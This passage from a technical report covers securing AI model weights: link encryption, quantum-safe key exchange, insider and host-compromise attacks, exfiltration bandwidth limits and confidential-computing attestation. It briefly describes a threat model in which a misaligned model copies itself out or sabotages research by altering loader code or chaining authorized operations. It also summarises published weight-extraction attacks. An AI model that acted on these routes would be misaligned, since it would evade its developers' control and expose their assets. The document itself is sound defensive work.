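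Interconnects and RDMA networks were built for speed among machines that trust each other, and they normally carry plaintext. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists model weights among the data readable on the interconnect during ordinary inference. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) states that RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication, and *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that RoCE exposes both headers and payloads.

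InfiniBand's "partition keys" are 16-bit labels in packet headers, not encryption keys. Oracle explains that switches drop packets whose label doesn't match the port they came from, and it uses the labels to separate customers who rent whole servers and have full control of them. Oracle also keeps a fixed map of the network, which exposes anyone impersonating another customer's network card, and every day it changes the passwords that protect the network's management. Nebius, another cloud company, describes the same use of partition keys in *InfiniBand™ networking for Compute virtual machines with GPUs*. These measures stop one customer from sending packets into another's cluster, but they would not stop someone who has tapped the fibre or controls a switch from reading the cluster's own traffic.

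Encryption of PCIe and NVLink traffic comes with confidential computing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the threat on PCIe as a bus analyser, a common debugging tool that sits between the host and the card and records all traffic. In Nvidia's confidential modes, the driver and the GPU agree on a key when the machine starts and encrypt the traffic between them with AES-GCM.

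NVLink encryption arrived later and depends on the GPU generation. On Hopper, the generation of the H100, the confidential mode for eight GPUs leaves NVLink in plaintext, for performance reasons according to a summary on NVIDIA's release announcement. Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits for NVLink, but owners could not use them at first. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that NVLink disappeared when he started an eight-GPU confidential machine, and is told that support would come in a later release. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could measure NVLink encryption on eight B200s. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends the protection across 72 GPUs.

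| Link | Encryption | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Between AWS data centres | On by default | AWS holds the keys |
| Between AWS servers on the ordinary network | On by default for some types | Both servers must support it |
| Host to accelerator (PCIe) | Optional | A confidential mode on Hopper or Blackwell |
| NVLink on Hopper | None in the eight-GPU confidential mode | |
| NVLink on Blackwell | Optional | Confidential mode, up to eight GPUs |
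| NVLink on Vera Rubin NVL72 | Offered across 72 GPUs | Part of confidential computing |
| InfiniBand between servers | None from partition keys | Encryption has to come from elsewhere |
| RoCE between servers | Optional | Some high-end network cards |
| Ultra Ethernet between servers | Optional | Part of the new standard |

Ultra Ethernet, in the last row, is an industry redesign of Ethernet for AI clusters. Its first specification appeared in June 2025 with its own security layer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*. BTW Media lists that layer as an optional feature, so a buyer cannot tell from the name on a switch whether the traffic is encrypted.

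Encryption adds little time to loading weights. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second over encrypted PCIe for each GPU. At that rate, eight GPUs loading in parallel would take 12 or 13 seconds to load the example's terabyte. In serving, the confidential mode lowered the throughput of a 229-billion-parameter model by about 3 per cent on eight GPUs and 1.5 per cent on four, though by 14 per cent in a test with very short outputs. Training steps took 11 to 13 per cent longer in two set-ups and 24 per cent longer in a third that used 8-bit numbers. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test whether the encryption is secure.

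The performance overhead may be higher between servers, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure it. Confidential mode blocks the direct path from the network card to GPU memory, so data has to go through the main processor at both ends. Encrypted training across many servers with this hardware therefore loses one of the main advantages of remote direct memory access (RDMA).

Bångsbo and colleagues tried moving the encryption into a programmable network switch so that the servers don't have to do it. Their prototype reached 1.9 gigabits per second, against 37.2 for plain RDMA on the same equipment. Transferring a terabyte would therefore take 70 minutes instead of under four. The prototype also used a simple cipher mode in which identical blocks of plaintext give identical ciphertext, and data still crosses the cable from the sending server to the switch unencrypted. The prototype shows that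 a switch can encrypt RDMA traffic, but it is far from able to support a frontier training run.

### Recording now to decrypt later

Someone who taps a link can store the ciphertext and wait for a way to read it. Older versions of TLS allowed a mode in which the host encrypted its secret under the service's long-term public key. A thief who obtained the matching private key years later could decrypt every session recorded in that mode. TLS 1.3 dropped the mode. In a full handshake, both sides now create new secrets for each session and discard them, so someone who later steals the certificate's private key cannot use it to decrypt earlier recordings.

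An attacker with a large quantum computer could decrypt the old recordings. Shor's algorithm could compute *a* from *g<sup>a</sup>*, and it works against the elliptic-curve version too. The attacker would have to repeat the computation for each session but would need no data beyond the recording. Symmetric encryption is much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best known general attack, Grover's algorithm, reduces the search for a 256-bit key from about 2<sup>256</sup> steps to about 2<sup>128</sup>, which is still infeasible.

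If weights are encrypted client-side, an attacker with a quantum computer would target the key request rather than the bulk transfer. A recording of the weight file is useless on its own, because the file is encrypted symmetrically, as is its data key if the KMS uses a symmetric master key. But the KMS sends the plaintext data key to the host inside a TLS session that began with a public-key agreement. In the example deployment, 100 replicas fetch the same data key at start-up, so the attacker would need to break only one of those short sessions and obtain a copy of the ciphertext from any source.

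ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024, replaces the vulnerable step. One side sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a fresh random secret and sends the result back. Recovering the secret without the private key means solving a large system of linear equations with small random errors added, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that, even on a quantum computer. Because ML-KEM is newer and less scrutinised than Diffie–Hellman, TLS software usually runs both and derives the session keys from both results, so an attacker has to break both. The common combination adds a little over a kilobyte to what each side sends, which is negligible next to the size of a weight file. Replacing certificates is less urgent, because forging a signature in 2035 doesn't help an attacker impersonate a server in 2026. Switching to ML-KEM doesn't protect traffic that an attacker has already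 recorded.

Whether this matters for weights depends on how long they must stay secret. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the general test as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the vulnerable cryptography takes *y* years, and an adversary will have a suitable quantum computer in *z* years, then some of the data is at risk when *x* + *y* > *z*. Nobody outside the most secretive programmes can be confident about *z*. If a model must stay secret for three years and its developer needs two years to upgrade, there is a risk if *z* is less than five.

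Three years may overestimate the commercial lifetime of weights, given how quickly newer models have overtaken those of 2023. The danger of misuse could last longer, because serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack is still useful after a better model comes out, although by then models with public weights may offer the same help. On the whole, weights are less of a concern than diplomatic cables or medical records. But ML-KEM is easy to add to ordinary TLS connections, and the connection to the KMS is the obvious place to start. Hardware takes longer to replace. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the agreement between driver and GPU as a Diffie–Hellman exchange, though recording that traffic would require a device inside the server, and an attacker with such access may have quicker methods, such as probing the server's memory bus.

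### Two encryptors in series, and disks by courier

RAND grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5, the level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, assumes that encryption on long-distance links might fail against such an attacker.

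Between facilities, the draft requires at least two inline network encryptors in series, from different suppliers. An inline encryptor is a dedicated box that encrypts everything leaving a site. The first box encrypts the data and the second encrypts it again, so if either has a flaw or a back door, the other's encryption still protects the data. Two boxes from one supplier could share the same flaw, so the draft follows an NSA rule requiring different manufacturers. Both boxes must be validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic modules, which includes protection against physical tampering. The draft leaves open whether this is enough or whether developers need the encryptors that the NSA certifies for government use.

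The draft also requires physically protected cabling wherever traffic from a weight enclave (an isolated network where machines can read the weights) travels outside the secured area. American rules for secure government facilities require such cabling only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. One benefit is that an attacker who cannot reach the cable cannot record the traffic. Inside the enclave, accelerators must encrypt everything they send each other, which rules out Hopper's eight-GPU mode.

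Each enclave sits in a single building and has no direct network connection to any other. Hardware limits the speed of its outgoing connection so that copying out the weights would take too long to be practical. The draft leaves the exact limit to be determined, but at one megabit per second, the example's terabyte would take about 93 days. Transfers too large for this connection must leave on encrypted physical media.

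Encryptors can run fast enough for transfers of model weights between sites. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *History of TACLANE Timeline* lists a 2024 encryptor that runs at up to 800 gigabits per second, a speed at which a terabyte takes ten seconds to send. But a link fast enough for authorized model transfers is also fast enough for a thief inside the enclave to send a model out.

The considerations for a stolen drive also apply to a disk sent by courier, but here the developer knows in advance that the disk will leave the building. Software inside the enclave should encrypt the weights before writing them, because some drives' built-in encryption has turned out to provide no protection. The key should travel separately, and only after the receiving site has confirmed that the disk arrived with its seals intact. If the disk disappears, the developer can destroy the key and send another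 disk encrypted under a new one. An attacker might also copy the disk in transit and put it back. Because the copy is encrypted under a symmetric key, a future quantum computer would be of little help in decrypting it, provided the key did not cross a network under a quantum-vulnerable key agreement. The receiving site still has to treat the disk as an untrusted device, because an attacker who had it for an hour could have changed its firmware.

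Physical transfer is poorly suited to training across several sites because machines in one training run normally exchange updates every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead use reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day on physical media, but they concede that distributed training may be infeasible under their rule about disks. In their draft, they therefore list as an open question whether long-distance links can be secured against states at all, even with several validated encryptors in series, and they invite evidence either way. If the links can be secured, the rule could be relaxed.

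### What a listener can still see

Encryption hides the content of a transfer but leaves its size, timing and endpoints largely visible. TLS leaves the addresses of both machines exposed and, in most connections, the name of the requested service. IPsec between gateways hides the addresses of the individual machines and exposes only those of the gateways. MACsec hides IP addresses from a tap on the cable, but not the hardware addresses of the devices at either end.

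A listener between storage and hosts in the example deployment would see about a terabyte go to each of 100 replicas. From that he could estimate the model's size, the number of replicas and the date of a new release, perhaps before the public hears of it. During training, the machines alternate between computing and exchanging results, so a long recording might show how long each step takes and when a run stops or restarts. None of this gives him the weights, but it could help him decide which link or building is worth a more expensive attack, and when.

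Developers can disguise the traffic pattern by padding transfers or sending dummy data at a constant rate. Both use up capacity, and hiding a terabyte transfer would require keeping the link equally busy all the time.

Encryption doesn't hide the volume of a transfer, which also works against thieves. An intruder who encrypts stolen weights before sending them out can hide what they are from any filter that inspects content, but still has to move the full terabyte across the boundary. The speed limit in the SL5 draft relies on this, since it applies to the number of bits sent regardless of their content. It works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave the enclave, and the draft calls for other controls when they are not.

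## Compromised compute hosts and insiders who may decrypt

A compute host receives the weights over an encrypted link, decrypts them and keeps them readable for months. An attacker who controls that host does not need to tap a link or steal a disk. He can read the plaintext in the machine's memory, or he can use the host's account to have the KMS decrypt the data key and then decrypt another copy from storage. Anyone else with decrypt permission can also use the second method, even if they have never logged in to a compute host.

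A stronger cipher doesn't stop an attacker who reads the weights from memory, where they are already decrypted, or an insider who has permission to decrypt them. Both would still get the weights if the developer replaced a 128-bit key with a 256-bit one, or added a second layer of encryption that the same accounts can open.

Reading a host's memory yields only what that machine holds, and the key management service (KMS) logs nothing because the read doesn't involve it. A decryption request can open any stored copy the account can download, but it has to go through the KMS, which can log, delay or refuse it.

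### Reading weights on a device the attacker owns

The clearest demonstration of the memory route is *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026), which used a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer for robots and other embedded uses. Naskar loaded three small models (two image classifiers and one text model) on the device. A separate program with root (administrator's) privileges then located the weights in physical memory through ordinary system interfaces and copied them. Every byte matched the original. The program exploited no software flaw, because the system gives root this access by design.

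The Jetson has unified memory, so its main processor and its accelerator share the same memory chips. Any program with full rights on the main processor can therefore read weights that are ready for the accelerator. The experiment tested access to memory, not file encryption, but weights from an encrypted file would have ended up in the same readable memory.

Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, took an unencrypted model from a phone. The model is part of SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024, which checks images in Google Messages and blurs those the model classifies as explicit. On a Pixel 6, the team found the weights by searching the service's files for a marker that identifies a common model format. The file stored the weights as 8-bit integers to save space, but it also held the scale factors needed to convert them back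 approximately. The team converted the model into a form that let them calculate small changes to an image that mislead the classifier.

Encryption would have defeated that search by hiding the marker. Guyomard and colleagues argue that it would not have protected the model, because someone with privileged access to the phone can intercept the decrypted weights as they enter the inference engine, the library that runs the model. Most of these engines are open source, so an attacker can study how they load a model. The team did not need to try this on SafetyCore, so their paper offers an argument but no test. Naskar's measurement is better evidence that privileged access is enough to obtain the decrypted weights.

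Naskar also proposes a defence, in which a circuit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts 64 bytes at a time. Plaintext then exists only in the accelerator's on-chip memory, which a hardware firewall closes to the main processor. The circuit encrypts a counter to produce a keystream, then combines it with the data by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕):

plaintext = ciphertext ⊕ E<sub>k</sub>(nonce, address ÷ 64)

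Here E<sub>k</sub> is the cipher under the model's key, the nonce is a number specific to the model, and the division is rounded down to a whole number. The address matters because if two blocks were encrypted with the same keystream, XORing their ciphertexts would cancel the keystream and leave the XOR of their plaintexts. Many models contain long runs of zeros, and if one of the two blocks is all zeros, that XOR is the other block's plaintext.

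The circuit can compute the keystream while it waits for the memory to deliver the ciphertext. On three platforms, Naskar measured 39 to 72 nanoseconds for a memory access and 4 to 17 for the keystream, so decryption should add almost no delay. However, nobody has made the chip yet. Its projected throughput of 22.1 gigabytes per second comes from a model that Naskar describes as an idealized upper bound, and an H100 reads its memory about 150 times faster than that.

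### How far the edge results carry over

A data-centre GPU usually has its own memory, separate from the host's, so an attacker with root access to the host cannot read it as directly as on a Jetson. But the attacker controls the driver and the serving program, and both can copy data back from the GPU. The weights also pass through main memory during loading. Without hardware isolation, root access is therefore probably enough to steal the weights, though the attack takes more work. Some data-centre chips, such as AMD's MI300A, share memory between processor and GPU cores, which makes them more like the Jetson.

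Getting root is the harder part of an attack in a data centre. An attacker on an edge device may own it, and can then work on it at home for as long as he likes. A data-centre attacker has to break in first or already work there. Naskar's experiment shows what an attacker can do with root on an unprotected machine, but not how hard it is to get root.

The size of the weights also makes them harder to steal from the data centre. ResNet-18, one of Naskar's three models, takes up about 45 megabytes, while the weights in the example deployment take up a terabyte, roughly twenty thousand times as much. A replica there needs at least thirteen GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, an intruder has to control two hosts to get a complete copy, then move a terabyte out of the building without being stopped.

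Jain and colleagues cite two attacks that come closer to data-centre conditions. In Hermes, a passive observer of PCIe traffic between host and GPU reconstructed neural networks without loss. In TunnelS, a host outside the serving deployment used modified drivers to copy GPU memory at high speed while the PCIe link was idle, without interrupting the model.

Jain and colleagues' own defence, CloakLM, shuffles and scatters the weights in GPU memory so that a raw copy makes no sense on its own. They describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". An attacker who controls the host's operating system can read the map for reassembling the weights, and Jain and colleagues exclude this attacker from their claims.

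### Shared GPUs and exposed clusters

An attacker who shares a GPU with the victim may not even need root. *LeftoverLocals*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2024, describes a flaw in how some GPUs handle local memory, a small, fast store that programs use for intermediate work. The affected GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so one user's program could read what another's had left behind.

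The team tested the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a seven-billion-parameter chatbot. A second program on the same GPU collected about 181 megabytes of leftover data per query. Roughly 80 megabytes of this was weights, far too little to rebuild the model but enough to identify which public model it was. The attacker could then download that model. The input to the chatbot's last layer was only about 4 kilobytes and leaked in full, so the attacker could repeat the final calculation and read the chatbot's answer to the other user. To keep the demonstration simple, the team had replaced one of the chatbot's calculation routines with a more conventional one.

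The attack would have worked less well on a secret model, because the attacker could not have taken the last layer from a public copy. Trail of Bits judged that layer's weights, about 128 megabytes, too large to steal whole. LeftoverLocals is therefore evidence that GPUs can fail to separate users and that fragments of weights can leak as a result, but it does not demonstrate weight theft.

The researchers tested eleven devices from seven vendors and saw the leak on Apple, Qualcomm and AMD products. Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia, whose GPUs make up most of the accelerator market, said its devices were not affected. The academic version, also titled *LeftoverLocals* (2024), notes that earlier researchers had found leaks between programs on Nvidia GPUs, even across virtualized environments. Trail of Bits suggests this history may explain why Nvidia already knew about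 such problems.

Apple has fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 processors, Qualcomm in a firmware update for some devices, and Imagination in a December 2023 software release. AMD's bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes its fix as an operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears its registers between them. The mode can slow the GPU down and is off by default, so an affected AMD card in a shared machine is protected only if an administrator has turned it on. A developer that dedicates its GPUs to one model avoids the problem, because no other user's program runs on them.

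The ShadowRay attacks, which the security firm Oligo first reported in March 2024, gave intruders control of whole clusters running Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it over the network. Its developers disputed that this was a flaw, because they intended Ray only for closed networks. An intruder who can submit jobs to a cluster can run code there, so he may be able to read the weights from memory if a model is loaded, or decrypt stored weights if the cluster's account has decrypt permission.

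The same flaw was still open in November 2025, when *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a new campaign that used it to turn clusters into a self-replicating botnet. Oligo researchers quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* said that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first discovery. Those servers were not necessarily compromised, and a botnet uses the machines' computing power rather than their models. But an attacker looking for weights could use the same access, even if the files on disk were encrypted.

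### Who can get the weights decrypted

Experts interviewed by RAND generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A list of accounts with decrypt permission would miss some of these insiders, because other people can also cause a decryption or collect its result.

**Administrators** who lack decrypt permission may still be able to grant it. Someone who manages the KMS can edit the rules on a master key, and someone who manages logins can reset a colleague's password and sign in as them. An administrator of virtual machines can save a snapshot of a host's memory to disk for troubleshooting. If that host is serving the model, the snapshot may contain plaintext weights, and only the snapshot store's encryption, if any, protects them.

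Engineers who can change the code that loads the weights can steal them even less conspicuously. The host's account requests the data key as usual, and the KMS releases it. The altered code then loads the model and also writes a copy elsewhere. Nothing in the KMS log looks unusual, because the request was legitimate. An outsider can do the same by compromising software that the loader depends on. RAND's examples include the December 2022 compromise of a package used by PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

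Many organisations keep an **emergency access** account that bypasses the usual approvals for using a key, so that someone can restore the service if the login system fails during an outage. Its password may be in a safe, and any use of the account should set off an alarm. An attacker who gets into this account avoids every approval the developer has added to the normal route.

RAND's proposed SL5 benchmark therefore bars all alternative access and key-retrieval systems, so a developer who loses the keys also loses the weights. At lower security levels, an emergency account is easier to defend if it takes two people to open, works for only a few hours and gets a new password after each use.

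An outsider who takes over any of these accounts gets the same powers, much as the Capital One intruder could have acted as one of the bank's own servers. The LastPass breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and the attackers went on to take a corporate password vault. RAND notes that the software's vendor had patched the flaw more than two years earlier.

Some outsiders recruit the employee instead. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide whom he works for. He can tell someone who thinks the company is too secretive that he campaigns for openness, or tell someone worried about AI that he wants to slow it down. He can also ask for a small favour, such as copying a harmless-looking file, and then threaten to report the employee for it.

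In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that might try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and they leave specific measures to later versions. Under the draft, experiments written by models run in confined machines outside the weight enclaves. Inside an enclave, only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may program interactively.

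How much a misaligned model could do depends on the accounts and machines it can use. A chatbot that only returns text normally has no way to read the weights it runs on. A model that writes and deploys infrastructure code can do much of what an engineer in that job can, including altering the loader. Signing helps against both the model and the engineer, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker may still extract data by combining operations that are each authorized.

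### Logs, approvals and revocation

Against insiders, encryption helps mainly by forcing them to go through the KMS. If the four stored copies in the example were plaintext, the developer would have to watch everyone who could read any of them, including storage administrators and backup archive staff. With client-side encryption, the developer can focus on watching the hosts, the KMS and the accounts that can access a key.

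The log of decryption requests is useful because there should be few of them. With two hosts per replica, the 100 replicas make about 200 requests when the service starts. If each replica then runs for 90 days, the hosts average a little over two requests a day. A request from an engineer's own account is therefore easy to spot, but one from an altered loader is hard to notice because it is one of the expected requests. The log doesn't record what happens after the KMS releases a key, and an attacker who reads memory leaves no entry in it. Trail of Bits similarly observes that a program that reads leftover data on a GPU leaves no record.

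An administrator who can erase log entries can decrypt without leaving evidence. RAND therefore recommends storing records of sensitive actions in a system that accepts new entries but allows no edits. The log should also cover changes to permissions, because an administrator might grant himself decrypt permission, use it and remove it within a minute.

Dual approval requires two authorized people to agree before an action goes ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people can decrypt the weights and that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of turning malicious or losing control of an account. If each can decrypt alone, one such failure is enough to expose the weights, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 18 per cent. If decryption needs two people, at least two must fail, and the chance falls to about 1.7 per cent. This is lower than the 4.9 per cent for five people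 who can each decrypt alone. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is not true if an insider recruits a friend or an approver accepts every request.

Thiergart and colleagues require dual approval for operations on protected models and their keys. They let a developer enforce this with software that waits for two approvals, or by splitting a key so that nobody holds all of it. One common method makes the key the point where a randomly chosen straight line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each of five custodians a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key. A single custodian learns nothing about the key, because one point fits every possible key equally well. But the machine that combines the two points holds the complete key, and an attacker on that machine can take it.

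Two people cannot approve every load, because replicas may restart at night. A workable arrangement is to let hosts decrypt automatically as long as they run approved code, and to have two people approve anything that could change the arrangement: new loading code, new accounts with decrypt permission, new copies of the weights and any decryption by a person. RAND warns that approval of code changes loses its value if a tool has a "force submit" option or if engineers can edit the files directly.

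**Revocation** means removing an account's decrypt permission or disabling the master key. It takes effect quickly, and in the example it disrupts service surprisingly little. Running replicas continue to serve customers, and only those that restart are affected. With 100 replicas that each run for 90 days, about one restarts per day, so a developer that suspects an intruder could disable the key for a day and lose about 1 per cent of its capacity.

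This makes it reasonable to revoke access on suspicion. A US Department of Defense report cited by RAND found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. The SL5 draft likewise links its insider-threat programme to suspension of access.

Revoking access blocks future decryption requests, but it does not recover keys or weights that an intruder has already taken. An intruder who controls a running host can keep reading its memory until someone shuts the host down.

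### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An attacker with plaintext weights still has to transfer them off the host, which takes time proportional to their size. One terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. At 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, so an intruder could finish before anyone had read the first alert. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 9.3 days, which gives the developer a realistic chance to notice and disconnect the host.

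| Outbound limit | Whole model (1 TB) | Reduced copy (100 GB) | Data key (32 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 26 nanoseconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 0.26 microseconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 26 microseconds |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years | 0.3 seconds |

The second column matters because a thief may not need the exact file. RAND notes that models often still work reasonably well when each weight is cut to 4 bits, which would halve the example's terabyte. In models made up of many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to set limits as though the useful size were at most a tenth of the file's, or 100 gigabytes here. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief could copy that much in less than a day.

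Text services can work with low limits on outbound bandwidth because their output is small. A replica that produced 10,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would send 0.32 megabits per second. The host needs a fast inbound connection to load the weights, but not a fast outbound one. The limit also has to cover every outbound path, including the management network and connections to other internal machines, or the intruder will send the weights to a machine with a faster outbound connection. Services that produce video need more bandwidth, and training clusters have to write whole checkpoints to storage quickly, so for them the limit has to sit at a network boundary further out.

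Limiting outbound bandwidth for each host is safer than setting one limit for the whole site. If 100 replicas each need 0.32 megabits per second, the site limit must allow 32 in total. An intruder who could use all 32 would get a terabyte out in under three days. An intruder limited to one replica's share would need about 290 days.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to that work. Which view is right probably depends on the work. Researchers who study a model's internals produce far more data than a chatbot does, and for them RAND suggests a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour on a server where they can run any code. That adds up to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 per cent of the example's weights.

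RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts, but this gives less protection than it seems to. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or two months for a 100-gigabyte copy.

Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft relies on such a limit, suggest ways for developers to work within it. Machines inside the enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or combine many results into one. A protected model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to run.

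### Stealing the key instead

None of these limits stops an attacker from sending out a data key. At 400 kilobytes per hour, a 32-byte key takes about a third of a second to send. In hexadecimal it is 64 characters long, short enough to copy onto paper or hide in a log message. Encrypting parts of the file with different keys hardly helps. The 707 tensor keys of the 32-billion-parameter model in CryptoTensors total about 23 kilobytes, which would take less than four minutes to send at the same rate.

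An attacker on a host can therefore send out the key and get the ciphertext from somewhere else, such as the storage service or an old backup. The terabyte of ciphertext then bypasses the host's slow outbound connection and comes from a system built to deliver terabytes quickly, where another download of an encrypted file may look routine. Different people can steal the key and the ciphertext, and neither has to take plaintext weights.

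The decryption key needs stricter protection than the weights, even though it is a much smaller file. People should have no way to display or export it, and hosts should erase it as soon as they have loaded the weights. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to have their own key store, which the host cannot read. Storage also needs a limit on outbound data, and the accounts that download ciphertext for backups should have no decrypt permission.

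With a single data key, an intruder on any host can open all four stored copies. Separate keys for the three regions and the archive would limit the intruder to the copy that host loads from.

A key is so small that its theft doesn't show up in network traffic, so a developer that finds an intruder on a host should assume the intruder took any key the host held during the intrusion. The developer then has to re-encrypt the stored weights under a new data key and delete every copy of the old ciphertext.

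## What confidential computing adds

An intruder on an ordinary compute host can steal the data key because the operating system can read whatever the loading program holds in memory. With confidential computing, the processor reserves part of main memory for one program or virtual machine, blocks everything outside it, including the host's operating system, from reading that memory, and usually encrypts the contents as they leave the chip. This protected area is a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel offers SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines, and AMD offers SEV-SNP for virtual machines.

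Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the effect of confidential computing as a separation of roles. The cloud company runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. A developer that rents its hosts therefore has to trust the chip maker's design and the secrets inside the chips, but no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators not to access memory.

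### Releasing a key only to approved code

The developer still has to get the data key into the protected environment without handing it to an impostor. In the example deployment, a host would load the model in these steps:

1. The host starts a virtual machine inside a protected environment. The processor computes a hash of the machine's initial code and configuration, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters a single byte.
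2. The loading program inside the virtual machine creates a pair of transport keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It asks a key broker, the service that decides whether to release the data key, for a challenge. This is a random number that the broker accepts only once.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version, the challenge and a hash of the public transport key. The GPU can sign a report about itself as well.
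4. The broker checks that the signature leads through a chain of certificates to the chip maker, that nobody has revoked those certificates, that the challenge is fresh, and that the measurement is on the developer's list of approved code.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key under the public transport key. The host passes the message on but cannot open it. The loading program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside the environment.

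The signature in step 3 is convincing because the signing key comes from a secret in the chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the chip maker knows that key, or the secret it comes from, and issues a certificate for the key. The challenge stops an intruder from reusing an old report. Including the transport key in the report stops him from forwarding a genuine report with his own public key to obtain the data key.

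Checking the measurement stops an attack that a KMS log cannot catch. If an engineer alters the loading code to write a second copy of the weights, the code's measurement changes and the broker withholds the key. But this protection requires the broker to be the only route to the key. If the host's account keeps its own decrypt permission, an intruder can skip the attestation and request the key directly from the KMS.

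The next table repeats the attacker positions and marks those where confidential computing makes a difference, assuming that the hardware works as designed and that both the CPU and GPU run in their confidential modes.

| Attacker position | Changed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen drive, leaked backup or intruder in the storage service | No | Client-side encryption already stops these attackers |
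| Tap on the network between storage and host | No | The traffic is already ciphertext |
| Tap on the link between host and accelerator | Yes | The confidential mode encrypts this link |
| Control of the host's operating system or hypervisor | Yes | Protected memory is closed to both, though the attacker can still shut the model down |
| Cloud administrator working remotely | Yes | Same as above |
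| Cloud technician with access to the motherboard | Hardly | Cheap devices can defeat the CPU's memory encryption |
| Outside access to accelerator memory | Partly | Access controls block software, but the memory holds plaintext |
| Insider's account with decrypt permission | Only if the developer moves that permission to the broker | The account could otherwise decrypt elsewhere |
| Intruder in the KMS or the key broker | No | He can release keys without a valid report |
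| Flawed or malicious approved code | No | It runs inside the environment with the weights |
| Whoever approves code | No | He can put a malicious program on the approved list |
| User who collects the model's outputs | No | The outputs have to leave the environment |

Attestation identifies code but doesn't check whether it is safe. If the approved serving software has a flaw that lets a remote user run commands, the attacker's commands run inside the protected environment, and the measurement taken at start-up still matches. A cluster that accepts jobs from strangers, as the Ray clusters did, would pass attestation and still let an attacker steal its weights. Encrypted memory may make such an intrusion harder to detect, because the host's monitoring tools can't read it.

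The role of approving code becomes as sensitive as that of people with decrypt permission, so the case for dual approval also applies to the list of approved code. No arrangement of keys prevents someone from using the model's outputs to train an imitation. Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets that SL5 must protect because of this risk of imitation.

### What Nvidia's GPUs protect

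Protecting only the CPU would do little, because the weights stay in accelerator memory for months and in the host's memory for only minutes. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. An article in ACM Queue reports that the H100 has an on-chip root of trust, the component its other security checks depend on. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it measures its own firmware, opens a secure session with the driver in the CPU's protected environment, and produces a signed report.

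Encryption on the PCIe link ends at the GPU's memory. According to Jain and colleagues, the confidential mode only controls which software may read the weights there. The memory chips share a package with the processor, which makes them much harder to tap than a server's removable memory modules. Jain and colleagues warn that someone who probes the hardware or bypasses the firmware could still recover the weights.

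The protection also depends on the CPU. The driver at the other end of the encrypted link and the program that holds the data key both run in the CPU's protected environment. An attacker who breaks into that environment can take the weights or the key before they reach the GPU, so the broker needs evidence about both processors. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in one procedure. It covers the H100 and the Blackwell B200, singly or in groups.

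Jain and colleagues point out that the protected area stops at the network between racks, and that a single machine without confidential computing breaks the protection of a distributed model. A replica in the example needs more than one server of H100s, but it would fit in the memory of eight B200s, keeping its weights in one server.

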